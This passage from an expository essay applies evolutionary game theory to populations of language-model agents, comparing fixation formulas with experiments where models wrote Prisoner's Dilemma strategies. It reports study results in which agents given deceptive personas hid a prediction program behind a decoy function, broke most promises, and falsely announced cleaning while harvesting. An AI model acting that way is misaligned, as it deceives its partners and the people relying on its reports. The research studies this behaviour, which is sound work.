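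Full access to a partner's code is a demanding requirement, and a neural network's weights are hard to interpret even with access. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), agents see only a single number that measures how differently their two policies decide. In one example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 3. An agent that lowers its threshold to 0.75 defects half the time, but the resulting gap makes its partner defect a quarter of the time, and the agent's average payoff falls to 2.75.

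Finding such an arrangement by training is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks against each other in a more complex version of the game. In all 26 runs, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. When they first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. Training is difficult because cooperating with similar partners brings no benefit until one exists. Copying solves that problem, because a copy-only agent's first duplicate is already a suitable partner.

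### Do language models recognise their own kind?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models, on a scale from 0 to 100%, how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When they were not told about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at a similarity of 80%, but never cooperated at higher scores.

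Many models therefore already tend to cooperate with their own kind, though the exact rates are uncertain because each setting had ten samples. But they lack a reliable way to recognize their own kind. When the models judged similarity themselves from each other's reasoning, they systematically rated one another as highly similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise. That suggests a high q but also a high e. A model such as GPT 5.4 mini could easily exploit a type that cooperated with nearly every partner, and the condition fails once e exceeds a third.

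### Cooperative and deceptive programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how language models behave when they can write programs that read each other. Agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each match, they saw the opponent's program and could rewrite their own. The three types of agent differed only in their assigned goal: maximise payoff, maximise it cooperatively and without deception, or maximise it with deception where useful. The same types also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

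Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then measured the average payoff of each type against each other type and put the results into replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers replaced both the cooperative and the deceptive type, whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive population were both stable, so which one prevailed depended on the starting shares. This infinite-population result doesn't show how often a lone cooperative agent would take over a small deceptive fleet.

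None of the three types cooperated only with copies of itself. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code much more in the first match than in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The cooperative type's success there is therefore better evidence for the benefits of reciprocity than for those of recognizing copies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to testing recognition. They asked two instances of DeepSeek-V3, which could not coordinate, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. If that figure measured q and checking did not reduce payoffs, selection would favour the type as long as e stayed below 28.5%. But the prompt also suggested TFT as a fallback, so some of the cooperation may have come from reciprocity. The test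 also could not measure e, because every partner had the same instructions.

These models can disguise their strategies. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned to use a decoy function to hide a program that predicted its opponent's next move, and to describe the result as a slightly improved version of a simple greedy rule. On average, though, the deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

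## Do the formulas match experiments with language-model strategies?

The most direct comparison comes from experiments that run a Moran process on strategies that language models wrote. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies in plain English, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. ChatGPT-4o then turned each description into a Python program. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game openly, the refine prompt made the model criticise its first answer and rewrite it, and the prose prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

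Each population had twelve agents, and copies inherited only an attitude. For every match, an agent drew a new program at random from the 25 with its attitude. Fitness was total payoff, which corresponds to w = 1. Copying continued until only one attitude was left. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times from an equal start (four agents of each attitude) and 100 times from a start with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents.

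The cooperative and neutral programs behaved almost identically. Most of them cooperated in the first round and then played roughly like TFT, so both kinds are conditional cooperators. Aggressive programs usually defected in the first round, but not all of them were AllD. Under the default prompt, aggressive programs written by ChatGPT-4o cooperated with cooperative partners in 26% of rounds, and those written by Claude did so in 15%.

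Aggression did worse than chance in nearly every condition. From the equal start, it took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. From the start with eight aggressive agents, it took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance.

### Newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each condition 500 times. All three companies have since released stronger models. The figures here come from a corrected version of the paper, which replaced four incomplete sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro strategies.

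The same pattern held here. Aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs from the equal start and in 12% to 65% from the aggressive majority, so it never beat chance. But the prompt mattered as much as the model. From the aggressive majority, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies won 12% of runs under the default prompt and 59% under the refine prompt. Refining made them less hostile to one another. Two aggressive agents earned 1.00 each per round under the default prompt, the payoff for constant mutual defection, and 2.43 under the refine prompt. The aggressive strategies that spread in the refined runs therefore cooperated most of the time, even though Sonnet had labelled them aggressive.

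### Putting the published payoffs into the formulas

The May study's payoff tables contain the four numbers used in the formulas. Type A is the cooperative attitude and type B is the aggressive attitude.

The newcomers did not start alone in these runs, so the formula for a single newcomer has to be extended. Traulsen and Hauert give the exact chance that i agents of type A take over:

φᵢ = (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…rᵢ₋₁) / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…r_(N−1)).

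The denominator is the same as before, and the numerator contains the denominator's first i terms. Without selection, the result is i/N. Because the cooperative and neutral programs are so similar, a rough calculation can treat the two cooperative and two neutral agents as one group of four with the cooperative payoffs. The table shows this calculation for three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

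| Model and prompt | a, b, c, d | Barrier x* | N must exceed | Aggression wins from 8:2:2, formula | Aggression wins from 8:2:2, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2.982, 1.890, 1.893, 1.000 | none | 2.0 | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prose | 2.979, 1.702, 1.971, 2.009 | 0.23 | 4.05 | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 2.574, 0.985, 1.796, 1.290 | 0.28 | 16.5 | 64% | 65% |

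Claude's cooperative agents earn more than its aggressive ones against either type of partner. They therefore face no barrier to spreading, and the aggressive agents nearly always lose even when they are the majority.

A cooperative agent among Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive agents earns 1.702, while the aggressive agents earn 2.009. Cooperative agents therefore have to get past a barrier, but it lies at a population share of 0.23, which is below one third. Weak selection favours a lone cooperative agent in any population of five or more. In the experiment, aggressive agents won 60% of 500 runs. The standard error is about 2 points, so this is clearly below the 67% expected under neutral selection.

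For Gemini 2.5 Flash, d − b is 0.305 and a − c is 0.778, which puts the barrier at 0.305/1.083, or 0.28. That would be low enough in a large population, but the minimum population size, β/α, is 2.769/0.168, or about 16.5, and the experiment had twelve agents. Aggression won 65% of runs, which is not distinguishable from chance in 500 runs.

Across all twelve combinations, not just these three rows, the formula's prediction differs from the observed share by 2.9 percentage points on average and by 6 points at most. Sampling error alone would produce an average difference of about 1.7 points. The formula does about as well from the equal start, at least for these three rows. It predicts shares of 2%, 16% and 22% for aggression, and the experiment gave 2%, 19% and 24%.

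In a 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies under the default prompt won 66% of runs from their majority start, which Willis and colleagues attributed to the strategies' evolutionary stability in the classical sense. But with payoffs of 3.00, 1.55, 2.09 and 1.81, weak selection favours a lone cooperative agent in populations larger than 6.2, so the aggressive type is not stable in a population of twelve by the finite-population standard. The exact formula gives the aggressive type a 58% chance of winning from the same start. The observed 66% is closer to what chance alone would give, but with only 100 runs the standard error is about 5 points, so the result doesn't rule out 58%.

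### Why this is suggestive and not a test

The experiments simulate a Moran process, which is also what the formula describes, so much of the agreement is guaranteed once the payoffs are known. The comparison does test whether four average payoffs are enough to describe 75 quite varied programs, and they nearly are. The comparison can't show that a firm or a market would copy agents in this way.

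The experiments also had three types of agent, and *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* (2018) points out that the exact two-type formula has no counterpart once a third type is present. Merging the cooperative and neutral agents would be harmless if they played identically, but under GPT-5.4 Mini's refined strategies, cooperative agents earned 2.85 from each other and only 2.31 from neutral agents. This is also the combination with the 6-point miss, where the formula gives aggression 22% and the experiment gave 28%.

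Selection was not weak either. At w = 1, the one-third rule and the minimum population size are not guaranteed to give the right direction, and they gave the wrong one for a four-round game in the firm of twenty. Here they happened to agree with the exact formula. A lone cooperative agent among twelve would take over 9.1% of the time with the Gemini 3.1 Pro payoffs, above the neutral 8.3%, and 6.1% of the time with the Gemini 2.5 Flash payoffs, below it.

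But no run began with a lone cooperative agent, so the minimum population size isn't really the right criterion. When newcomers start with a third of the places, the large-population threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.44, well above Gemini 2.5 Flash's barrier of 0.28. Four newcomers should therefore have a slight advantage, although a single newcomer has a disadvantage. This is why the formula gives aggression 64%. If the four newcomers had a disadvantage, the figure would be above 67%. The experiment's 65% is compatible with a slight advantage, no advantage or a slight disadvantage for the newcomers.

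Redrawing the programs does little harm to the formula because fitness is proportional to payoff, so lucky and unlucky draws nearly average out. But it removes a kind of selection that a real operator would cause. Willis and colleagues chose this design so that no single program could spread within its attitude, whereas a firm that copied its best agent would copy the program too. If one of the 25 aggressive programs were much better than the rest, the average aggressive payoff would then be a poor predictor of which type took over.

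### Four Chinese models

In the May study, each company's model translated its own strategies into code (a Google model did this for both Geminis). A model that wrote good strategies but poor code could therefore look less cooperative or less aggressive than it was. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) removed this problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies, which came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

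Aggression again stayed below chance from the equal start, winning 1% to 23% of runs. Results differed more among the four laboratories than between the Chinese and Western models. Under the default prompt, aggression won an average of 5.0% of runs in both groups, but the figures ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar also had DeepSeek V4 retranslate a tenth of the strategies. Aggression's share moved by at most 4 points under the default prompt, but in five of twelve combinations the most frequent winner changed between cooperative and neutral. The studies' counts of how often "cooperative" came first can therefore change with the translation, so aggression's share is the better measure.

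Qwen3-Max's default strategies are close to the textbook case of TFT against AllD. Their payoffs per round are a = 3.000, b = 0.999, c = 1.004 and d = 1.000, which match to three decimals what TFT and AllD would earn in a game of 1,000 rounds. The barrier is about 0.05%. From a start with eight aggressive agents, the formula gives aggression 20%, and the experiment gave 19%.

By contrast, GLM-5.1 under the prose prompt has a barrier of 0.29 and a minimum population size of about 22. Aggression won 70% of its runs, the highest figure without noise in either study. Of the 24 combinations in the May and August studies, only this one and Gemini 2.5 Flash's prose strategies have a minimum population size above twelve, and the highest among the other 22 is 6.7. Aggression also won most often from the majority start in these two combinations.

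The formula's largest error is for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the prose prompt, where it predicts that aggressive agents win 58% of runs, but they won 48% in the experiment. The neutral agents probably account for most of this gap. DeepSeek's aggressive agents earned 2.16 per round from cooperative partners but only 1.67 from neutral ones, so treating neutral agents as cooperative overstates the aggressive agents' earnings. Neutral agents won 32% of those runs and cooperative agents won 21%, although the two groups started in equal numbers. Across the August study's twelve combinations, the formula is off by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

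### Noise

All three studies also ran versions in which each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Aggression did better with this noise in almost every case. In the May study, its share from the equal start rose from 2–27% to 14–40%, and it won 52–77% of runs from the aggressive majority.

Aggressive agents won more runs with noise than without it. Yet in the 2025 payoff tables with noise, they earned no more than cooperative agents against any type of opponent, under any prompt and for either model. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because an agent can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one and so has less reason to retaliate.

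The payoffs also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that noise weakens selection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default cooperative agents earned 2.99 from one another without noise and 2.07 with it, so they lost most of their advantage over aggressive agents, which earned about 1.5 in both cases. When all agents earn similar amounts, the outcome depends more on chance, and chance alone would have aggressive agents win a third of the runs from an equal start. With these payoffs, the exact formula predicts that noise will raise the aggressive agents' share of wins from 5% to 13%. In the experiment, it rose from 4% to 15%.

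Calculations for TFT and AllD show the same effect. With 10% of moves flipped, two TFT players spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each earns the average of 3, 0, 5 and 1, or a = 2.25. The other payoffs become b = 1.20, c = 1.60 and d = 1.29. TFT still has a low barrier of about 0.12, and weak selection still favours it in populations of five or more. But α, which measures how strongly weak selection favours TFT in a large population, falls from 1.99 to 0.47. In a population of twelve, AllD's chance of winning from a majority of eight rises from 20% to 54%.

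Weaker selection can't fully explain the change, because it can only move results towards chance, and some results went past it. With noise, Qwen3-Max's default aggressive strategies won 44% of runs from the equal start, up from 1%, and 77% from the majority start, so aggression had an advantage in those runs. The models also wrote separate strategies for the noisy game in the May and August studies, so some of the change may come from the new strategies rather than the flipped moves.

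If noise only weakens selection, a firm could restore the conditional cooperators' advantage with a larger fleet or a longer record of earnings. But a larger fleet would make things worse if noise increases the payoff from aggression.

### When agents can talk

Communication might help agents tell accidental moves from intended ones. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this in November with Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. The model chose each move during the game instead of writing a program in advance. The games lasted 30 rounds, with the same payoffs and the same 10% chance of a flipped move. Each agent had a hidden persona: neutral (maximise your payoff), benevolent (don't deceive or exploit) or deceptive. In half the games, agents could send each other one sentence per round.

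Messages helped the honest agents recover from accidents. After a round of mutual defection, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. The deceptive agents' partners stopped trusting them, and both sides ended up defecting.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs in replicator dynamics, not a Moran process. Because each pairing had only 15 games, they repeated the calculation on 2,000 resampled versions of the payoff table. Without messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the versions. With messages, selection eliminated the deceptive type, and a benevolent population was the most common outcome, stable in 70%. In the paper's payoff table, benevolent agents earn 1.90 against each other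 and 1.68 against deceptive agents, while deceptive agents earn 1.63 against benevolent agents and 1.45 against each other. Under the finite-population inequality, selection therefore favours a benevolent newcomer among deceptive agents at every population size.

A second game, with four players, gave the opposite result. Each round, an agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up pollution that would otherwise reduce everyone's harvest. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages, while the others earned 2.14. With messages, it earned 7.13 and the others 1.38. It announced that it was cleaning, harvested instead, and relied on the others to keep the pollution down.

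An agent that has been cheated in the two-player game can stop cooperating with the cheat, but an agent that stops cleaning in the four-player game harms the other honest agents as much as it harms the liar.

### From pairs to groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper from the research group that ran the original experiment, examines this problem on a larger scale. Its 512 simulated users choose an assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and tell it to be selfish or collective. The assistants play anonymous group games for 20 rounds and see only how many others cooperated. In the public goods game, each player keeps one point or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among the players. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two points if at least half the group contributes. In the common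 pool game, players harvest from a stock that regrows only if enough of them hold back.

The experimenters ran each game in groups of 4 and in groups of 64, with the same 512 users. The table gives the share of users with collective assistants at the end, and the group's total payoff on a scale from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible).

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
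|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If payoffs had no effect on copying, half the users would have collective assistants. Selfish assistants dominated all three games in groups of 64, where total payoffs collapsed, but only the collective risk game in groups of four.

This is partly because an individual contribution matters less in a larger group. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each point in a group of four and one thirty-second of it in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, a contribution changes the outcome only when the group would otherwise fall exactly one contribution short. If every other player has a 50% chance of contributing, that happens 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64.

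Reciprocity also works differently in anonymous groups, where a conditional cooperator can respond only to the group's total, whereas a TFT agent in a pair responds to one partner. The conditional cooperator must therefore either tolerate some free-riders or punish everyone because of them.

The one-third rule can't simply be applied to group games, because it depends on the payoff gap between the two types changing in a straight line as the newcomers' share grows. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, review the replacement. Let a_k be what a type A player earns when k of its fellow group members are also A, and b_k what a type B player earns in the same company. In a large population, weak selection favours a lone A newcomer in a game with m players if

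m·a₀ + (m−1)·a₁ + … + 1·a_(m−1) > m·b₀ + (m−1)·b₁ + … + 1·b_(m−1).

With two players this is the familiar a + 2b > c + 2d. As before, the groups with few newcomers count most.

In the public goods game, a strict conditional contributor contributes in the first round and continues only while everyone else does. Against free-riders in a group of m players, it loses 1 − 2/m points in the first round, and after that nobody contributes. In a group of its own type, it earns 40 points over 20 rounds, where a free-rider in its place would earn about 22. Weak selection favours it in a group of four, where the weighted gain is 18.5 and the weighted loss is 4.5, and still favours it in a group of six, by 18.3 to 13.3, but not in groups of seven or more. In a group of 64, the weighted loss is about 2,014, and the game would have to last more than 2,000 rounds to make up for it.

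Under a more tolerant rule, there can be more than one population share at which contributors and free-riders do equally well. Suppose that in groups of four a contributor continues as long as at least two of the other three contributed. Three such players keep contributing alongside a lone free-rider, who earns 50 points where a contributor would earn 40. Contributors do worse than free-riders when they make up less than about 15% of the population, better between 15% and 72%, and worse again above that. In an infinite population, contributors starting above 15% would settle at 72% and neither type would take over, which can't happen between TFT and AllD. Gokhale and Traulsen note that a game with m players and two types can have up to m − 1 of these equal-payoff points, so knowing where one lies is no longer enough to tell whether weak selection favours the newcomer.

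Small groups also give cooperators a better chance of meeting only each other. If 40% of users have collective assistants, a collective assistant in a random group of four has three collective partners 6.4% of the time. In a group of 64, the others are almost never all collective. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* suggests that the high earnings of these uniformly collective groups keep the collective type common when groups are small.

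The simulation is also far from the limits in which the pairwise results hold. Selection isn't weak, because the population size times the selection strength is 512, even though payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the largest possible lead makes a user copy a peer only 73% of the time. Mutation isn't rare either, since on average about 1.3 users per generation have their assistant's attitude redrawn at random. In runs with selection four times stronger or four times weaker, stronger selection generally led to fewer collective assistants in both group sizes, and larger groups still carried the greater risk of poor outcomes.

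Zúñiga Bolívar sees a tension between this study and his own finding that cooperative strategies usually win, and leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains it. Direct evidence supports a third possible explanation, the number of players in each game. The share of collective assistants in the public goods game fell from 40% with groups of 4 to 11% with groups of 64, although the models, the copying rule and the 512 users were the same.

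## What happens if payoffs change as the agents change?

Every calculation so far held the payoffs a, b, c and d fixed as the population changed. A firm that keeps retraining its agents can't assume they will stay fixed. More capable agents can do more with the data or computing time that a partner lends them, and they may also gain more by cheating. Operators change prices and rules. Agents that share a resource can deplete it, as the assistants did in the common-pool game.

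If better agents earn three times as much from every outcome, a, b, c and d all triple and the invasion barrier x* stays the same. But the payoff gaps also triple, which makes selection about three times stronger. In a large fleet, that can change whether selection favours TFT. With 1,000 agents, four-round games and w = 0.005, Nw is 5, and selection favours a lone TFT agent in this game up to an Nw of about 12. Tripling all payoffs has roughly the same effect as raising Nw to 15, so selection no longer favours TFT, even though its barrier is still one fifth.

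### A growing temptation

Capability might also raise only one payoff. If agents get better at exploiting partners, for example, the temptation payoff T might rise while R, P and S stay at 3, 1 and 0. In a four-round game between TFT and AllD, a = 12, b = 3, d = 4, and AllD's total against TFT is c = T + 3, so the barrier is 1/(10 − T).

| T | c | Barrier x* | Does weak selection favour a lone TFT agent? | Which type holds a large population longer? |
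|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.20 | yes | TFT |
| 6 | 9 | 0.25 | yes | TFT |
| 7 | 10 | 0.33 | borderline | TFT |
| 8 | 11 | 0.50 | no | borderline |
| 9 | 12 | 1.00 | no | AllD |

As temptation increases, the barrier rises slowly at first and then very fast. The first extra point adds 0.05 and the fourth adds 0.50. A developer who saw the barrier rise from 0.20 to 0.25 would have little warning of how much two or three more points would raise it.

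These limits apply to large populations. In the firm of twenty, weak selection stops favouring a lone TFT agent when T reaches 6, and AllD holds the firm longer than TFT does once T passes 7.2. Longer partnerships help TFT, because each extra round offsets two more points of temptation. In a ten-round game, T would have to reach 19 before the barrier rose to one third.

If T is above 6, two agents that take turns exploiting each other earn more than two that always cooperate. Neither TFT nor AllD can take turns, so the table still holds for a contest between them, but a firm with such payoffs might end up with a third type of agent that can.

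### When payoffs evolve along with strategies

The table treats the rise in T as imposed on the agents from outside. Selection can also cause such a change, as Stewart and Plotkin (2014) found by simulation in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*. Their populations had 100 players, who met in pairs to play the cost-and-benefit version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with cost C, benefit B and no last round. Each player's strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

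Each population started with a benefit B = 3 and a cost C = 1. At first only strategies mutated, and cooperative ones came to dominate. Then payoffs began to mutate as well. A mutation shifted a player's own B by up to 0.1 in either direction, and C moved with it so that B always equalled 1.25C + 1.75. Benefits and costs both rose, and defecting strategies took over. The average payoff often fell, even though mutual cooperation would have given a higher payoff than before.

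The collapse happens in four steps:

1. In a cooperative population everyone earns B − C per round. Raising C by one point raises B by 1.25, so a player with higher costs and benefits earns slightly more, and its payoffs spread.
2. Each such change lowers the ratio B/C. When C reaches 7, B is 10.5 and the ratio has halved from 3 to 1.5, although mutual cooperation now pays 3.5 instead of 2.
3. At a lower ratio, fewer cooperative strategies can resist defectors. By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, 71% of the strategies that cooperate with their own kind resist every invader at a ratio of 3, but only 21% do at 1.5. For strategies that defect against their own kind, the figure rises from 13% to 30%.
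4. Defectors take over. Since they all earn zero whatever B and C are, selection no longer pushes the costs back down.

TFT is among the strategies that resist invasion at any ratio above 1, because a game without a last round gives it unlimited time to make up for its first loss. In a shorter game it has no such protection. In this version of the game, TFT's barrier against AllD over n rounds is

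x* = 1/[(B/C − 1)(n − 1)].

With four rounds and the starting payoffs, this threshold is one sixth. Along Stewart and Plotkin's line, it rises to one third when B = 4.67 and C = 2.33, and to one half when B = 7 and C = 4.2. The payoff per round for mutual cooperation also rises, from 2 to 2.33 and then 2.8, so TFT agents earn more from cooperating with each other even as they approach the point where they lose their advantage.

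Whether cooperation collapses depends on how costs and benefits are tied together. Stewart and Plotkin found no collapse when mutations raised the benefit and left the cost alone. When costs rose faster than benefits, cooperation became more common, because selection among cooperators then favours lower costs, which raises the ratio of benefit to cost. The collapse doesn't require strong selection, since it also occurred when population size times selection strength was about 1. It also occurred when payoffs mutated more rarely than strategies.

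In a further version, players that were exploited could evolve to recover part of the benefit they had lost. Cooperation collapsed as before, and then the recovered share rose until the Prisoner's Dilemma became a snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the best reply to a defector. Players that alternated between cooperating and defecting took over.

For AI agents, how B and C change together has to be measured. An agent that learns to get more out of the same shared data raises B without raising C, which is harmless. An agent that makes larger deals, and has to commit more computing time to keep each one, raises both. A firm could check whether the benefit-to-cost ratio, B/C, rises or falls from one generation of agents to the next. Average earnings would be a poor warning sign because they rise at first.

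### When defection spoils the game

Payoffs can also change in a way that punishes defectors. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied stochastic games, in which the players' moves determine which game they play next. If defection leads to a game with lower payoffs, cooperation can evolve even when it would fail in each game played alone.

In the four-round game with T = 8, the barrier is one half, so weak selection opposes a lone TFT agent. Halving every payoff leaves the barrier unchanged. But the barrier falls if two agents start in the original game and any defection moves them to the halved game for the remaining rounds. Two TFT agents still earn 12 each. A TFT agent that meets AllD earns 1.5, from 0 in the first round and 0.5 in each of the other three. AllD earns 9.5 against TFT and 2.5 against another AllD agent. The barrier is then 1/3.5, or about 0.29, and weak selection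 favours TFT in any population of more than 50.

AllD still gains one point by defecting against another defector. But exploiting a TFT agent becomes less profitable, because the defector then has to play a game with lower payoffs. An operator could create this effect deliberately, for instance by lowering the spending limit of any pair of agents whose bargain failed.

As long as each pair's moves affect only that pair, the same formula applies. Four average payoffs again describe a contest between two types, what each type earns against itself and what it earns against the other. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* uses this method to compute the chance that one type takes over, assuming rare mutation and users who compare payoffs in pairs.

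### When everyone shares the damage

A defector that depletes a common resource hurts agents it has never met, so payoffs depend on the make-up of the whole population. Joshua Weitz and colleagues added such a resource to the replicator dynamics in 2016. In their model, defecting has the higher payoff when the resource is plentiful, so defectors spread and deplete it. Cooperating then has the higher payoff, so cooperators spread and restore the resource. The population can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Andrew Tilman, Joshua Plotkin and Erol Akçay generalised the model in 2020 and found that the outcome depends partly on how fast the resource changes compared with the strategies.

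Those models assume an infinite population, so a type can become extremely rare and still recover. In a firm of twenty agents, if a swing left only one or two cooperators, they could easily disappear, and the cycle would stop until retraining produced a new cooperator.

*Environment-dependent payoffs in finite populations* (Xu, Zhang and Xie, 2013) extends the one-third rule to payoffs that change linearly with the number of A agents. For a large population, the condition is still a + 2b > c + 2d, where a and c are the payoffs when half the agents are A, and b and d are the payoffs when a quarter are A. The two shares differ because an agent meets A partners mostly when A is common and B partners mostly when A is rare.

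Suppose the temptation in the four-round game is 5 when TFT is absent and grows as TFT becomes more common. A constant temptation had to be below 7. This one only has to be below 7 when half the agents are TFT, so it can rise to almost 9 by the time TFT has taken over. A lone defector then earns nearly as much as the TFT agents around it, so they have little protection against the first few defectors.

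Xu and colleagues also let the benefit of cooperation grow with the number of cooperators. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, this didn't help cooperators, because defectors enjoyed the larger benefit too. In a game that was partly a snowdrift game, the growing benefit gave cooperators the advantage, however small the snowdrift part was. This result depends on the benefit continuing to grow with the population. For a shared resource with a maximum value, a small snowdrift part might not be enough.

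### When payoffs fluctuate at random

Prices and demand also change for reasons unrelated to the agents. Unlike the luck in earnings considered earlier, which affected each agent separately, these changes alter the game for the whole fleet at once.

Under weak selection, the one-third rule survives such shocks if a, b, c and d are average payoffs and the fluctuations are not too large. Kroumi and Lessard (2023), in *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model*, derived the correction for a Wright–Fisher population in which each of the four payoffs varies independently from one generation to the next. In a large, well-mixed population, their condition can be written as

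a + 2b + w(0.2V_c + 1.2V_d) > c + 2d + 0.3w(V_a + V_b),

where V_a is the variance of a, and so on. Variable payoffs count against a type and in favour of its rival. A good week for defectors also raises the average fitness they compete against, which limits their gain, whereas a bad week lowers that average and makes their loss worse. Kroumi, Martin and colleagues, in *Effect of Variability in Payoffs on Conditions for the Evolution of Cooperation*, found the same direction for the Moran process, and Li and Lessard (2020), in *Randomized matrix games in a finite population*, had earlier derived conditions on the variances for a Prisoner's Dilemma in a large population.

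Every correction has w as a factor, so it is tiny unless the variance is about as large as 1/w. At T = 8 in the four-round game, TFT falls one point short of the condition. At w = 0.01, fluctuations in what two defectors earn from each other could make up that point only if their standard deviation were above 9, more than twice the average payoff of 4.

How payoff fluctuations affect TFT depends on how agents are copied. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) assume that fitness rises exponentially with payoff. Under that assumption, fluctuations help the rarer type. Fluctuations in the temptation payoff alone slightly hurt TFT in this model but help it in Kroumi and Lessard's. If agents compare payoffs in pairs, as users choosing between two assistants might, Wang and colleagues find that fluctuations have no effect.

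Larger payoff fluctuations can let cooperators and defectors coexist, as well as shift a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' model, this coexistence can last a very long time in a large population, even in a Prisoner's Dilemma that defectors would otherwise win.

The speed of the fluctuations matters as well. Take the firm of twenty at w = 1, with ten-round games and a temptation that is either 5 or 35, with equal probability:

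| Temptation | Chance that a lone TFT agent takes over |
|---|---|
| constant at the average, 20 | 1.8% |
| drawn afresh at every replacement | 3.1% |
| fixed for longer than a takeover lasts | about 6% |

Only the last figure is above the neutral 5%. When conditions change slowly, half of all TFT newcomers arrive in a favourable period and have a 12% chance of taking over, while the other half almost never succeed. Calculating from the average payoffs would wrongly imply that selection opposes TFT. Under very weak selection this error disappears, because the chance of taking over is then linear in the payoffs, so the average chance equals the chance calculated from the average payoffs.

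Payoffs may also differ from place to place. Lessard (2024), in *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games*, considers a population spread over several sites, each with its own game. If agents move between large sites often enough, the whole population behaves as if it played a single game with average payoffs, weighted by each site's long-run contribution of descendants. If agents rarely move, a newcomer's type has the advantage when it is risk-dominant on the average payoffs. When agents play a four-round game at many similar sites, with T = 5 at half of them and T = 10 at the rest, the average barrier is 0.4. A lone TFT agent would therefore be at a disadvantage if movement were frequent but have an advantage if it were rare.

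Two papers extend the theory to agents that meet only their neighbours. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) gives a weak-selection formula for any two-player game. The payoffs a, b, c and d enter the formula only as a weighted sum, so average payoffs can again replace random switching between games. The weights depend on who meets whom, and the threshold need not be one third. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) finds that switching between two games can favour the takeover of cooperation more than a fixed game does.

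Average payoffs are a worse guide when selection is strong and the population is very large. Kroumi (2026), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs*, shows that a rare newcomer's ability to invade an infinite population under strong selection depends on the average logarithm of fitness, because growth multiplies across generations. If the residents' fitness alternates between 4 and 20, it averages 12, but over two generations they grow only as much as a type with a steady fitness of about 8.9. A newcomer with a steady fitness of 9 would spread among them.

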